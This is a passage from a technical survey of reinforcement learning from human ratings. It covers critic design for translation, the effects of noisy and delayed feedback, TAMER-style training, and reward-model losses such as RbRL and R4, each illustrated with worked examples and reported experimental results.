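V avoids the problem with rare words because it averages over all possible next words, weighted by their probability, so a misjudged rare word barely changes it. V is also a single number for each position, which takes fewer parameters to learn. Most importantly, errors in the critic do less harm with V, because they make the updates noisier but leave their average correct, while an error in Q pushes the system in a wrong direction that more samples do not correct.

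The noisier gradient estimate sometimes works better. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried using their critic only as a baseline for the single-sample gradient. On a small set of 153,000 German–English sentence pairs, this scored 22.24, against 21.66 for the full sum over words. On more than 12 million English–French pairs, the full sum scored higher, with 30.85 against 29.83. Both methods in the second comparison also included some ordinary training on references. V suits a learner that has only ratings, but a learner with references may do better with Q.

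### What clean ratings achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested the V-based algorithm on translating transcripts of TED talks from German and Chinese into English. They first trained a system for each language on about 190,000 sentence pairs in the ordinary way, by making the words of the reference translations more probable. Each system reached its best score on a separate development set after ten passes through the data. They then trained the critic separately on translations sampled from the finished system.

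In the rating phase, the system went through 167,000 German and 165,000 Chinese sentences once and received one simulated rating for each. The researchers ran every experiment five times because both the sampled translations and the noisy ratings involve chance. For comparison, they also trained the original systems in the ordinary way, with one pass over reference translations of the same sentences. The table shows the results with undistorted ratings, in BLEU points.

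| | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU before the rating phase | 38.26 | 32.79 |
| Gain from ratings | 2.82 | 1.08 |
| Gain from references | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Test BLEU before the rating phase | 24.94 | 13.73 |
| Gain from ratings | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| Gain from references | 1.48 | 1.18 |

Sentence BLEU is the average rating of the translations the system sampled during the rating phase, including the early ones, when it had hardly learned anything. Test BLEU is measured on unseen sentences and pools word counts across the whole test set, so the two scales are not comparable.

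Training on ratings raised sentence BLEU much more than training on references, although a reference contains far more information than a rating. Training on ratings directly optimizes the score reported in the table, while ordinary training optimizes a different objective and yielded little further improvement after ten passes. On the test set, ratings did slightly better than references for German and slightly worse for Chinese.

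The two measures diverged further when Nguyen and colleagues started from a system with only one pass of ordinary training. For German, training on ratings raised sentence BLEU by 7.07 points, while training on references raised it by 2.94. On the test set, ratings led to a gain of only 1.61 points and references to a gain of 3.94. This is probably because sentence BLEU is measured on randomly sampled translations. A poorly trained system spreads its probability over many words and often samples a bad one, so it can raise its sentence BLEU by concentrating probability on the words it already ranked first. That doesn't improve its test score, because on the test set the system always outputs the most probable word.

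The fully trained systems improved further with more ratings, gaining a total of 6.73 points of sentence BLEU for German and 4.56 for Chinese after five passes over the same sentences. Real users would rarely rate new translations of the same sentence five times, and even a single pass of 167,000 ratings would take about 460 hours at ten seconds per rating. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used the same algorithm for comparison but limited the feedback to 10,000 sentences to reflect the cost of human raters.

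### What each distortion cost

The researchers then repeated the training with distorted ratings and measured how much of the gain in undistorted sentence BLEU remained.

Coarse rating scales did little harm. The systems improved as much with six or more levels as with continuous scores. Rounding to six levels shifts a score by at most 0.1, which is small compared with the randomness of sampling each sentence. Below six levels the gain shrank steadily, but it was still at least a point with only two.

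Noise was more harmful, but the systems lost nothing when its variance was about 20 per cent of that in the human ratings, which corresponds to errors about 45 per cent as large as the human ones. At the full human variance, they lost around 30 per cent of the gain, leaving improvements of roughly 2 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese. At two and five times the human variance, the gain shrank quickly, though the systems still ended up better than they started.

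A loss of 30 per cent is small considering how noisy the individual ratings are. For a German translation of average quality, with a score of 38, the standard deviation of the noise is about 24 points. The algorithm can still learn from such ratings because an error that averages zero and doesn't depend on the words the system chose adds nothing to the update on average. The algorithm can subtract a baseline for the same reason.

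Skew had little effect unless it was extreme, and in most settings the systems kept at least 90 per cent of the gain. Generous raters had no effect on the Chinese system and reduced the German system's gain by 7 per cent. The harshest rater, with ρ = 4, reduced the gain by up to 35 per cent. The critic probably accounts for much of this robustness. It learns from the same skewed ratings, so V falls along with them, and a translation that is better than expected usually still has a positive advantage.

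Test BLEU followed a similar pattern, with losses mainly under very coarse, very noisy or very harsh ratings.

### Limits of the experiment

These results concern BLEU, which Nguyen and colleagues used as the true reward before adding noise taken from human ratings. BLEU would score "the storm over the village" above "the violent storm above the capital". A system that raises this reward comes closer to one particular reference, but readers may not find its translations better. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) compared automatic measures with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 translation systems and concluded that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), other measures had agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did in every round of an annual comparison.

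Replacing BLEU with a newer measure would only partly solve this. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of that comparison, in which raters based on large language models were the best at telling which of two systems was better overall. But learning from one score per sentence depends on ratings of individual passages, and on those, three simpler measures of similarity to a reference outranked the language-model raters.

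The errors were also independent, so they could cancel out over thousands of sentences. By contrast, a rater who always marks down long sentences would shift the average update, and the algorithm would learn to write short ones. Skew is the only lasting bias in the experiment, and it depends only on a translation's BLEU score.

Over 95 per cent of the sentences in the rating phase had already appeared in the ordinary training, together with their reference translations. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in sentence BLEU therefore mainly shows how well ratings improve translations of familiar sentences; only the test set measures performance on new ones.

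Learning from ratings may also be easier on familiar material. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulated the choice of a single word with the single-sample gradient. The right word became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. In a real German–English system, when the right word was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. A system that has already trained on the reference translations is more likely to rank the right word near the top.

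Choshen and colleagues also questioned whether the rewards matter at all. Training with BLEU as the reward raised their system's test score from 30.31 to 30.73, while giving every output a reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. They suspect that much of the gain comes from concentrating probability on words that were already likely, which can happen whatever the reward.

This explanation fits the 2017 results less well. When every rating is the same, V soon equals that rating and the advantage disappears, so that system would learn almost nothing from a constant reward. The gain also shrank as the rating scale became coarser, which suggests that the system was using the information in the ratings. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found no notable benefit from a constant reward either. In their experiments, BLEU rewards with an average baseline added 4.6 points when the TED talks were new to the system, but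 0.7 when it had already trained on them. The overlap in the 2017 study could have made its gains smaller than they would be on new material, even if the overlap also made the right words easier to find.

Finally, translation is an unusually simple environment. Adding a word changes the sentence predictably, and a bad translation does not make the next source sentence harder. When a robot pushes a chair, the chair may end up somewhere different each time, so the robot's final rating depends on the chair's movements as well as the robot's decisions. V can average over these random movements but cannot predict them, so they add noise to the learning signal for every earlier decision.

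A text system can also return to any point in a sentence and try again. *VinePPO* (2024) uses this to replace the learned critic when training language models on mathematical problems. It samples several continuations from an intermediate point and takes their average score as the value of that point. This worked better than a learned critic, which estimated values poorly. The method suits mathematics because a program can check each answer with very little computation. With human raters, every extra continuation would need another rating. A robot halfway across a room would have to return itself and the chair to their earlier positions before each new attempt.

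## Ratings of single steps: delay, gaps and consistency

Rating an agent while it acts makes credit assignment easier, because a person can press "bad" when a robot hits a chair, for example. But these ratings arrive slightly late, cover only some of the steps and are sometimes wrong.

### Acting on predicted approval

TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in 2009, turns learning from such comments into a prediction problem. The trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the program converts each press into a number h. The agent describes its state s and action a by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts h as a weighted sum of them:

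Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

After each key press, it corrects every weight in proportion to its error, using a small step size α:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α (h − Ĥ) fᵢ

The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval.

Suppose the robot faces the chair and predicts an approval of 0.2 for stepping forward and 0.1 for stepping left. It steps forward, and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. With α = 0.1 and a single feature equal to 1, the prediction falls by 0.12 to 0.08, so next time the robot steps left. Because disapproval pushes the agent to try something else, Knox and Stone needed no separate mechanism for exploration. But the agent may never try a good action that the trainer doesn't know about. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change, since her silence could mean that she is satisfied, distracted or gone.

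Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. An earlier program that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

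A TAMER agent learns which action the trainer approves of in each state, but it does not learn the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the trainer therefore has to micromanage. An agent that adds up future rewards could learn from a much simpler signal, such as −1 for every step until it reaches a door. If somebody moved a chair into its path, this agent could plan another route, provided it had a model of how the room works. The TAMER agent would need new ratings for each step of the detour.

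Knox and Stone found that considering only immediate approval worked best in tasks that end at a goal. People approve more often than they disapprove, so an agent that seeks the most total approval may collect more by delaying the goal. Immediate approval is also easier to learn, because the agent only has to predict the trainer's next response.

### Feedback that arrives late

The Tetris agents placed less than one piece per second, so it was usually clear which placement a key press referred to. In another of the 2009 experiments, 19 people trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley, and this agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in less than 200 milliseconds, and people often take much longer. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) reports that its 13 participants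 needed about 660 milliseconds to react when a simulated robot's arm began to move, which is enough time for the car agent to take four more actions.

One remedy is to spread each signal over several recent steps according to a delay distribution, which gives the probability of each possible reaction time. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For the car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. The agent compares the signal with the weighted average of its predictions for these steps, and each step contributes to the correction in proportion to its share.

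A poor guess about the delays can slow learning. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and had people train agents to play an Atari bowling game from images of the screen. After 15 minutes, six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. They assumed that all delays up to 4 seconds were equally likely. Agents learned less well when eight people trained them with a distribution suggested in the original TAMER work, which puts most delays under a second.

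Warnell and colleagues think this happened because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, which put their comments 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The wide distribution assigns just over half the credit to that interval, and the narrow one only about 1 per cent. The right delay therefore depends on both how fast people react and when the result of an action becomes visible.

Another remedy, described in a survey by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, is to pause the agent after every step until the trainer has had time to respond. Pausing removes the ambiguity, but it can change the task and is impossible with a real helicopter in flight.

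### A simulated observer with known delays

An experimenter can set the exact delays of a simulated trainer, which are unknown for a human one. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulated observer to rate an agent's moves in an eight-by-eight maze. A move is rated +1 if it brings the agent closer to the goal, counted in squares along rows and columns, and −1 otherwise. The rating arrives immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The learner is not given these probabilities and divides each rating equally among the last three steps, as if the three delays were equally likely.

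To see the effect of this mismatch, suppose the robot collides on one step, which earns −1, and every other step earns +1. The table gives the average signal each step receives if the observer responds to every step.

| How the learner assigns credit | Two steps before | One step before | Collision | One step after | Two steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the latest step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
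| One third to each of the last three | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| By the true delay probabilities | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

A learner that ignores the delay assigns most of the blame to the step after the collision. The collision gets the lowest value by a small margin with equal thirds, and by a clear margin with the true probabilities.

The robot's choice between hitting the chair and avoiding it depends on how far the collision scores below the 1.00 that a good step in its place would earn. Without any delay, this gap would be 2. With delay, it is 0.60 if the latest step gets all the credit, 0.67 if the credit is split into equal thirds, and 0.92 if it is split by the true probabilities. Spreading the credit keeps the agent from putting all the blame on the wrong step, but it restores little of the lost gap unless the learner knows the delays fairly well.

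Arakawa and colleagues compared four methods, three of which also use the maze's own reward of +1 at the goal and −0.01 per step:

- DQN, a standard deep-learning method, ignores the observer and estimates Q, the long-run return of each action, from the maze's reward.
- Reward shaping adds the observer's signal to that reward as if it had arrived without delay.
- Deep TAMER uses only the observer's signal.
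- DQN-TAMER learns Q and the predicted feedback Ĥ separately, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on Ĥ shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so about 37 per cent of it is left after 10,000 steps.

Reward shaping outperformed DQN when feedback was immediate, but the two performed about equally when it was delayed. Less frequent feedback slowed every method that relied on it and hurt Deep TAMER most. In further tests, the observer left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving with the help of the maze's reward. DQN-TAMER outperformed the other three methods in these tests, in both the maze and a harder task in which a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger.

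Unlike an agent trained on ratings alone, DQN-TAMER could fall back on a correct reward when the feedback was poor or absent. That reward also helps when the observer punishes a correct move because the way round a wall leads away from the goal. Such errors lose their influence as the weight on Ĥ shrinks. The comparison also cannot show how much spreading credit contributed, since reward shaping and DQN-TAMER differ in how they combine the two signals as well as in how they treat delay.

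Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. The recognition software confused approval and disapproval about 15 per cent of the time, and the car still learned. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, the signal factor J was 0.7.

### Gaps in the feedback

An agent with no other reward to learn from can use a model of the trainer. In *GUIDE* (2024), a person watches the agent and gives continuous feedback, which the program converts into a reward for each step and adds to the environment's reward. A neural network also learns to predict the person's feedback from the agent's states and actions. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), this model replaces the person once they leave, so the agent continues training with a simulated rater built from one person's feedback, and any mistakes in the model go uncorrected.

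Simulated observers usually leave gaps in their ratings at random, but people do not. Mathewson and Pilarski had participants comment on a simulated robot that was learning to make its left arm copy its right. Participants commented less while the right arm was moving between positions than once it had settled. Some made more than 400 comments in a run, others far fewer. The simulated trainer used for comparison responded to a random 10 per cent of the steps, about 1,040 per run, and was right 80 per cent of the time.

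When ratings are missing at random, the rated steps are still a representative sample of the learner's behaviour, though a smaller one. The participants, however, gave the least feedback about movements from one position to the other, and longer training would not change that. Feedback also becomes rarer over a long session, according to several studies that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite. A simulated trainer with a fixed response rate reproduces neither pattern.

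### How often against how well

A trainer with limited attention can comment more often if she takes less care over each comment. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, compared the effects of the frequency and accuracy of advice, using a simulated robot that must wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. The robot earns 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ends the attempt and −0.01 for any other step. A second agent that has already practised the task sometimes advises the robot on its next action, whereas a rating judges an action already taken.

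Cruz and colleagues varied the probability of receiving advice and how often the advice was correct, which they called its consistency. They trained 100 agents in each condition. When advice was available a quarter of the time, advice with 75 or 80 per cent consistency was hardly better than none. At 95 per cent, the robot did about as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice made little difference, and at 75 per cent consistency it slightly reduced the reward.

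These results make sense because errors accumulate over an attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 20 steps, and the robot gets advice on five of them and always obeys. The chance that all five pieces of advice are correct is 24 per cent at 75 per cent consistency and 77 per cent at 95 per cent consistency. If the 75 per cent advisor spoke at every step, the chance that all the advice was correct would fall to 0.3 per cent. A wrong instruction can end the attempt at once, before the robot can average it against better ones.

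Ignoring some of the advice can limit the harm from bad advice. When the advisor was unreliable, robots that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than robots that always followed it. When the advice was perfect, following a quarter of it was still much better than learning alone.

A rating error changes an estimate rather than directly forcing a bad action. If the error is random, later ratings of the same action can correct the estimate. Frequency should therefore matter more for ratings than it did in this experiment, and the threshold between 80 and 95 per cent probably does not apply to them.

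Learners also did better with an advisor that knew both ways to do the task about equally well than with the one that had earned the most reward in its own training. The top earner had done so by nearly always using the shorter way, and it had never visited some of the states on the longer one. Its errors were concentrated in the states it did not know, a pattern that a single consistency setting cannot reproduce.

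### Marking moments of progress

Raters can also judge a recording afterwards and mark only the moments that stand out. This gives the agent more detail than one final score without requiring a comment on every step. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this method at DeepMind for agents that follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. Raters marked where the agent made progress towards the current goal or moved away from it. If a person had asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll counted as progress and dropping it on the floor as a setback. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode and more than five million in all. Because they could move back and forth through a recording, their reaction time mattered much less than it does in live training.

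The marks become a reward by way of comparisons within an episode. A progress mark between two moments means that the rater prefers the later one, and a setback means that she prefers the earlier one. Abramson and colleagues train a neural network to assign a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, setting β to 1 and using the utilities of the two moments in place of the total rewards of two segments. They skip any pair with both kinds of mark in between, since the overall direction is then unclear. The agent's reward for a step is the change in utility:

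rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the utility is 0.5 when the robot faces the chair and 1.7 once the robot has passed it. The model gives a 77 per cent probability that a rater prefers the later moment, and the robot receives a total reward of 1.2 for moving from the first to the second. If it rolls back to a utility of 0.5, it loses 1.2. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly making and undoing the same progress.

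Abramson and colleagues also tried predicting at each step whether a rater would mark progress, mark a setback or leave no mark. This worked less well in preliminary experiments. One possible reason is that the exact moment a rater marks is partly arbitrary, unlike the order of two moments on either side of the mark.

The researchers started with agents that had learned by imitating people, then trained them on the new reward while continuing the imitation training. In live sessions, people judged 89 per cent of these agents' interactions successful, about 93 per cent of the rate human players achieved in the same role. Agents trained only by imitation did significantly worse. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on exact, programmed rewards for six simple tasks. Those agents did well on these tasks but poorly on the more varied requests that people made.

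Marks still depend on the rater recognising progress as it happens. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may favour judgements that are easy to make locally, which would produce short-sighted agents. A robot that has to back away from the door to get round the chair may learn to avoid that step if raters often mark it as a setback. Judging longer stretches of behaviour would help raters see what such a step leads to, but would leave the agent with fewer judgements to learn from.

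## Learning a reward function from rated trajectories

The network that Abramson and colleagues trained on raters' marks is a reward model. Researchers use such models because agents need far more feedback than raters can give. White and colleagues, for example, trained simulated robots for 4 million steps, using 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Each rating covered a 50-step segment, so the Walker ratings covered at most 50,000 steps, or 1.25 per cent of training. The reward model supplies rewards for the other steps, and the agent learns from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

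Training alternates between the agent and the reward model. In the Walker task, White and colleagues updated the reward model every 20,000 steps. They trained several reward models on the same ratings and asked the simulated rater to rate the segment on which the models' predictions differed most, since that rating should be the most informative.

### Dividing a rating among the steps

Most methods assume that a segment's rating reflects the sum of its step rewards, but different sets of step rewards can have the same sum.

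Suppose the robot's steps come in three kinds: an ordinary step worth f, a collision worth c and the arrival at the door worth d. The rater reports the exact undiscounted return of each run. The run through the chair has two ordinary steps, a collision and the arrival. The detour has five ordinary steps and the arrival. This gives two equations:

2f + c + d = 8

5f + d = 10

The true rewards, f = 0, c = −2 and d = 10, satisfy both. So do f = 2, c = 4 and d = 0, but an agent trained on these rewards would ram the chair as often as possible and have no reason to go to the door. A third run removes the ambiguity. If the robot takes six ordinary steps and gets a rating of 0, f must be 0, and only the true rewards fit.

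The least-squares method in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) applies the same idea to many trajectories with noisy totals. It picks the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals. Metz and colleagues train a neural network in this way, by minimising the average of

(rating − sum of predicted step rewards)²

More data helps only if the trajectories vary in ways that separate the rewards for different events. If the robot always crosses a mat just before it reaches the door, no number of ratings can show how much of the 10 comes from crossing the mat. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study cases in which several reward functions fit even unlimited data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same best policy.

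Potential shaping is one harmless way to change a reward function. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that equals zero at the end of the task. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), and Φ is 5 when the robot is past the chair but not yet at the door, and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gets an extra 5 for passing the chair, loses 5 if it goes back, and gets 5 less for reaching the door. These changes cancel over a complete crossing, so the total reward and the best route stay the same.

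*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every step's reward can be harmful when learning from preferences in tasks of variable length. Subtracting 2 from every step's reward lowers the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the preference between them does not change. But the run through the chair takes four steps and the detour takes six, so their returns fall from 8 and 10 to 0 and −2, and the worse route now has the higher return. Rating methods that use only the relative size of returns have the same weakness if all their segments are equally long. This weakness does not matter for Walker and Quadruped, where every episode has the same length.

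Learning from totals also takes more data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, consider trajectories of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that a learner with a fixed set of rated trajectories needs on the order of H⁴/ε² of them to come within ε of the best return. Doubling the trajectory length at the same ε therefore requires 16 times as many ratings. Ren and Xie attribute one factor of H to the missing step rewards. The same growth appears in an example with only two actions and an environment that responds deterministically, so difficulty in exploring or predicting the environment cannot explain it.

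The number of trajectories needed can be far higher if the rating is not a sum. Ren and Xie show that when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps in each. For 20 steps, that is about a million.

### Sorting returns into rating classes

Fitting summed rewards directly to ratings treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), a method by White and colleagues, avoids this assumption by learning the boundaries between rating classes.

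The reward model first predicts the return R̂ of every rated segment. RbRL then rescales these returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

R̃ = (R̂ − lowest R̂) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

Next, it places boundaries so that the number of predicted returns in each class matches the number of segments the rater put there. Suppose five segments have rescaled returns of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, and the rater called two segments bad, two ok and one good. The first boundary falls halfway between the second and third returns, at 0.35, and the second halfway between the fourth and fifth, at 0.8. The boundaries therefore differ between a harsh rater and a generous one.

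The third step turns each return into class probabilities. For a class with lower boundary Bᵢ and upper boundary Bᵢ₊₁, the probability is proportional to

exp(−k (R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product of the two brackets is negative inside the class and positive outside it, so the class that contains the return is always the most probable. The constant k represents the rater's reliability. With k = 30, the probabilities that the segment at 0.5 is ok, bad or good are 97, 3 and 0.3 per cent. With k = 1, they are 37, 33 and 30 per cent.

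The loss for a segment is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the rater chose. With k = 30, the loss for this segment is 0.03 if the rater chose ok, 3.6 if the rater chose bad and 5.9 if the rater chose good. Training changes the step rewards to reduce the sum of these losses.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) objects that this kind of loss ignores the order of the classes, so that mistaking a 3 for a 4 counts the same as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of the general formula, but in RbRL the order enters through the boundaries. The derivative of the loss is proportional to the distance between the midpoint of the chosen class and the average midpoint of the classes the model predicts. A return that is two classes off therefore gets a stronger correction than one that is one class off.

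Wu and colleagues add a second loss, the squared difference between the predicted return and a target computed from the rating. The target is ln(1 + nr/2), where r is the rating and n is the number of steps in the segment. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3, so the target for the worst behaviour is far below the others, which are close together. The model also learns how to weight the two losses, giving more weight to the one with the smaller current error.

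With 2,000 simulated ratings per run, the combined loss outperformed RbRL on six control tasks. It also outperformed training on the true reward when the number of classes was suitable. This is possible because an agent can learn more easily from a learned reward than from the true reward that defines success.

### How many classes

In White and colleagues' tests with evenly spaced classes, finer scales helped Walker but hurt Quadruped.

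Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to unbalanced data when adding rating classes lowers performance. Most ratings come early, when the agent behaves almost at random, so some classes get many segments and others get very few. This can only be part of the explanation. If the classes are evenly spaced, the lower of two covers three times as much of the range as the lowest of six, so it collects even more of the poor segments.

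The paper's own results for Quadruped are also evidence against this. With the original probability formula, six classes beat two at all five tested values of k. At k = 1, the average return was 478 with six classes and 149 with two. The returns varied widely between runs, but there is no fixed best number of classes for a task.

Other settings mattered as much. When Rose and colleagues changed the activation function, a component of the reward model's neural network, the return on a running task with two classes rose from 130 to almost 300. On the same task, RbRL with two classes worked better when the simulated rater called a segment good at a return of 12.5 or more than when that boundary was 7.5, 10 or 15.

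The value k = 1 gave the best result in four of six combinations of task and number of classes. This value implies a rater who chooses almost at random, but these simulated ratings contained no errors. A low k probably helps because the model's predictions can never become confident, so every rating keeps influencing the predicted rewards.

### Learning from the order alone

Ranked Return Regression, or R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs neither boundaries nor k. At each training step, it draws one rated trajectory from every class and predicts their returns. It then ranks the trajectories by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest, and compares the ranks with the ratings. The loss is

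(1/n) × the sum of (rank − rating)²

where n is the number of classes.

Suppose the three trajectories have ratings of 1 (neutral), 2 (good) and 0 (bad), and their predicted returns give them the ranks 0, 2 and 1. The model has placed the good trajectory correctly but swapped the other two. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If it had instead swapped the good and bad trajectories, the loss would be (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8/3, four times as large.

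Ordinary ranks cannot guide training, because a small change in a return usually leaves them unchanged. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which approximate ordinary ranks but vary smoothly with the returns. Training can then raise the step rewards in trajectories that rank too low and lower them in those that rank too high.

R4's loss is provably lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every trajectory a higher return than all the trajectories in lower classes. If a function orders the classes correctly, the ranks in every draw equal the ratings and the loss is zero. Conversely, any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, and if the function puts them in the wrong order, that draw has a positive loss.

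The true reward is always among these functions if the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent it. The proof still holds if the soft ranks are off by up to about 0.41 with four classes. RbRL has no such guarantee. Its loss is lower for particular returns within each class, so a wrong reward function can have a lower loss than the true one.

R4 is guaranteed not to rule out the true reward function, but it may not learn it. If the rater gives three stars to both the detour and the run through the chair, a reward function that gives the run through the chair a higher reward can have zero loss, as the true one does. The network, its starting point and any other training penalties determine which function R4 learns.

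The researchers first compared R4 with RbRL on fixed sets of simulated ratings, with the same number of trajectories in each class. This isolates the effect of the loss. On a robot arm, the final average return was −20 with R4 and −39 with RbRL. On a double pendulum and a running robot, the final returns did not differ significantly, but agents learned significantly faster with R4.

In a second comparison, the simulated rater judged segments while the agent was learning. The table shows the average final return over five runs. PEBBLE received as many preferences as the other methods received ratings.

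| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 has a large lead on four tasks and does not differ significantly from RbRL on the two Quadruped tasks. But the runs differed in more than the loss. For R4's first 40 ratings in the walking task, the simulated rater used 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100, and it later merged the low classes, leaving ten. An agent that could barely stand therefore received much more detailed ratings than evenly spaced classes would give it. RbRL ran in its default configuration. RbRL's Walker result of 77 is also far below the averages of more than 830 that Rose and colleagues obtained with RbRL at every value of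 k, though they used a different learning algorithm. The comparison on fixed ratings is therefore better evidence for the loss itself.

### Ratings in a neighbouring class

R4's guarantee assumes error-free ratings, so the researchers also tested R4 with errors added. They used the double pendulum, where R4 and RbRL reach similar final returns with clean ratings. They picked a share of the trajectories at random and moved each one's rating up or down by one class with equal probability. R4's performance fell as this share grew, but with 80 per cent of the ratings moved, it still did about as well as RbRL did with 10 per cent moved.

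Ratings with an error rate of 80 per cent still preserve much of the ranking between trajectories. If two trajectories belong to the two middle classes of a four-class scale, the better one still gets the higher rating 68 per cent of the time. They tie 16 per cent of the time, and the worse one is rated higher in the remaining 16 per cent. Two trajectories that started two classes apart can tie but cannot reverse order.

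The errors also largely cancel out. A trajectory in a middle class is as likely to move up as down, so its average rating stays correct. The researchers show that, for a given trajectory, the expected loss equals

(rank − average rating)² + the variance of the rating

The model cannot influence the variance, so it does best by matching the average rating. R4 can therefore recover the right order as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. The derivation ignores the fact that errors also change which trajectories R4 draws for each class.

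These errors are particularly easy for R4 to handle because they are small, symmetrical and unrelated to what the robot did. If raters regularly scored a flashy but poor run above a good one, the averages would be in the wrong order and R4 would learn that order. The test also covers only one task and does not show which part of RbRL makes it so sensitive.

### Scoring an episode without dividing it

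Some goals do not break down into rewards for individual steps. If a robot should visit three places in any order and then leave, the value of reaching the door depends on which places it has already visited. One solution is to learn a score for the whole episode.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, did this for episodes rated only good or bad. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the approach to K levels, from 0 to K − 1. They describe a trajectory τ by a list of features φ(τ) and give each level its own list of weights wᵢ. The probability of score i is

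P(i) = exp(wᵢ · φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ(τ))

The agent tries to maximise the average score, Σ i P(i). After each episode, the algorithm finds the weights that make the scores so far most probable. It then adds a bonus that shrinks as episodes accumulate to the estimated score, and looks for the policy with the highest total. The bonus makes the estimate optimistic, so the agent does not dismiss behaviour too early because of a few low scores.

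Elahi and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total score the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy. They prove that regret grows roughly as √N. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes. The result assumes that the agent already knows how likely each action is to lead to each state.

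However, the bound grows exponentially with the maximum size allowed for the weights, so Elahi and colleagues use a much smaller bonus in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the scores determine the weights, which is never completely true, because adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every level leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing the weights of one level at zero would remove this ambiguity but would require changing the proof.

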